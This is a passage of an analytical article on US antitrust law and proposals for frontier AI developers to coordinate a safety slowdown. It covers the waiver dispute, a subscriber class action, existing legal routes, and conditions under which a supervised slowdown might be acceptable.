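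Joint limits on training or release dates carry the most antitrust risk. A developer may postpone a model for six months on its own, but four developers that promise each other to do so have agreed to restrict output. Holland & Knight contrasts a mutual promise to slow down with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably view the research agreement much more favorably, although that agreement might do little to slow the race.

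### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He proposed three steps. First, developers would give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. This requires no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards and limits on development. Finally, coordination would extend to other countries, including non-democratic ones.

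The second step caused the legal dispute. Holland & Knight explains that developers might agree on checkpoints that require a model with a certain dangerous ability to pass certain safety tests before further development. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the kinds of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He wanted the government to mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

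OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support the same day. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

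Critics responded within days. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote on 13 September that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver, as The Indian Express reports. The next day Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing law could deal with dangerous products and that AI was not exempt from it.

Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, was even more suspicious. On 15 September he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to entry. He called the combination "moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Ferguson was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic.

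The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate safety and security work, so no exemption was needed.

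Senators had been working on an exemption before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The companies' request also seems to have grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. On the same day Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

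### The lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs' main evidence of an agreement is the public statements of 12 September. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several developers, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking Congress or federal agencies for regulation or an exemption (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*).

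To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement and did not merely hold the same opinion. They do not need a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement from how film distributors responded to a proposal that each knew the others had received. However, Altman's post only supported slowing down in general and promised to admit outside evaluators. It did not mention a release date or a limit on compute. Private messages in which the companies set such limits would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger.

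Damages could be large because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose a slowdown reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month for six months. The loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. Plaintiffs would find that loss hard to prove, though, because nobody knows which models the companies would otherwise have released.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate itself from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This procedural decision did not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

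In November four non-profit organisations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the non-profits won, a court order would make all five companies stop without any agreement between them.

### The bill and the guidance in November 2026

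The defence bill has moved slowly. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* shows that lawmakers were still negotiating a final version in November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Public reports do not show that the AI exemption is still part of the negotiations. If this Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the next one will have to start again.

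Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By mid-November, they appear to have published neither a replacement nor an update of the cybersecurity guidance for AI.

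### Routes short of an exemption

Developers can use several existing routes, and most of them protect joint safety work much better than a joint slowdown.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Sharing technical information about threats | Agreements on training, capabilities or release dates |
| Business review letter | A specific plan that the Justice Department has said it does not intend to challenge | Lawsuits by customers, rivals or states, and anything outside the plan |
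| Cooperative research statute | Joint research, which courts must judge by the rule of reason | Most limits on what members research or sell separately |
| Limits imposed by government | Each company's obedience to a binding rule | Private agreements that go beyond the rule |

In their 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information, such as the technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, was unlikely to break antitrust law. The statement is a model for sharing information about AI incidents, but Mondaq notes that it does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development. It also describes only how the two agencies would enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but it does not stop customers from suing.

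Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department used this procedure to approve an electricity research institute's plan for sharing cybersecurity information. Reviews often take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A similar promise would make the procedure far more useful to AI developers.

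The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research stronger protection. Courts cannot treat it as illegal per se, and members that notify the government in time are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. A shared laboratory that tested models for deception would probably qualify. But the Act excludes most restrictions on research that members do outside the joint project, so it would not cover members' promises to stop their own training runs.

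Binding government limits avoid the antitrust problem because each company follows the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public in June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Developers could not safely treat such a request as permission to coordinate. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had tacitly approved their joint buying programme.

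### Does the law already allow genuine safety work?

Those who say existing law is enough are right about the work most of them describe. Developers can share information about incidents, fund research and build common tests with fairly little legal risk. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

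But the claim is weak when applied to a slowdown, unless "genuine safety work" excludes slowdowns by definition. Kanter and Amodei are partly discussing different things, since Kanter is defending the legality of joint security work while Amodei's second step includes limits on compute. If safety requires a slowdown, being free to exchange threat reports is not enough.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether firms that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or business review letters. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* may forbid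 it and because antitrust officials have no expertise in safety. If that expert is right, guidance could clarify the law on joint research but could hardly make a slowdown legal.

Uncertainty may also deter work that is legal. Even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they must consider the cost of a long lawsuit and the risk that a court will order the company to hand over internal messages. This is a good reason to publish guidance quickly, but a weak one for exempting agreements that the law probably prohibits.

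### Would a waiver protect the leaders?

A slowdown that binds only its members should help outsiders catch up. Its effect on the lead within the group depends on what the members agree to limit. The table adds an outsider to the two-firm example. This outsider starts with 50 units of compute, grows by 50% a year like the rival, and never joins the agreement.

| Agreement between the leader and its rival | Leader's compute relative to its rival's after three years | Leader's compute relative to the outsider's after three years |
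|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74 | 9.48 |
| Each halves its growth rate | 3.46 | 4 |
| Neither grows by more than 25% a year | 2 | 2.31 |
| Neither exceeds 400 units | 1.19 | 2.37 |

The leader starts with twice its rival's compute and four times the outsider's. If both members halve their growth rates, the leader still pulls away from its rival, though more slowly, and the ratio between the leader's compute and the outsider's stays the same. As with compulsory caps, a common growth limit keeps the lead within the group constant, and a common ceiling nearly removes it. An outsider that doubled its compute every year would have 400 units after three years, overtaking a leader limited to 25% annual growth, which would have 391.

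On these figures, a slowdown on its own is a poor way to protect the leaders. Ferguson's objection is much stronger when the exemption comes with regulations that bind everyone else. Suppose a new rule requires tests costing $50 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of a leading developer's $30 billion annual budget for new models, but 10% of a newcomer's $500 million budget. The leaders could also slow outsiders by jointly preventing them from copying, or by persuading cloud companies to refuse customers who had not joined the agreement.

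A slowdown may not help much unless it also binds companies outside the agreement. If they are free to overtake the leaders, the most dangerous work may move to companies with fewer safeguards. A public rule could apply only to developers near the frontier, exempting small companies until their own models became dangerous enough. That would address much of Ferguson's concern without letting the leaders set conditions for their competitors.

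### What could make a joint slowdown acceptable?

Any developer should be able to join the agreement on published terms and vote on safety standards that affect it. Open membership would address the concern that the agreement would be a private club. China Daily, a state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But open membership does not address the main cartel objection, because an agreement between ten companies restricts more of the market than one between four.

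Government supervision helps much more, provided officials decide how long the slowdown lasts and what it covers. Simply signing off on a plan the companies wrote would not be enough. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to treat California's wine pricing system as the state's own policy because the state enforced producers' prices without reviewing them. That case concerned state law, but the same test would suit a federal waiver.

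Supervision could also reduce the exchange of secrets. Developers need to know that nobody is cheating, but showing each other their training plans would also make it easier to coordinate prices and products. Each company could instead report to a government agency or an embedded evaluator, which would tell the others only whether that company had complied. An evaluator that passed one company's plans to another could become part of an illegal agreement.

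Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the president approve supervised, voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Participants have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under these agreements. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Given the Act's purpose, it is less clear that the power covers an agreement to produce less.

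Agreements under section 708 expire after five years unless the government renews them, which would be far too long for AI. A waiver might last 12 months, with renewal only if the members had completed specified safety work and outside evaluators still saw a danger. An expiry date limits the harm from a bad agreement but does not make the agreement lawful. An expiry date can also create the "dry tinder" problem described earlier, unless the agreement also limits stockpiles of chips and methods.

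What the waiver covers matters as much as how long it lasts. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains a narrow exemption that allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats but not to fix prices, divide markets or discuss future competitive plans. Congress could write a similar exemption for sharing information about AI incidents and safety tests without much danger. To exempt slowdowns, it would have to specify which training runs or releases companies could delay, and keep ordinary antitrust penalties for everything else.

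An American waiver would not protect the companies from antitrust law abroad. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers enough, but the companies would have to prove that theirs qualified. They would therefore need either approval in Europe or a public rule there that required the same slowdown.
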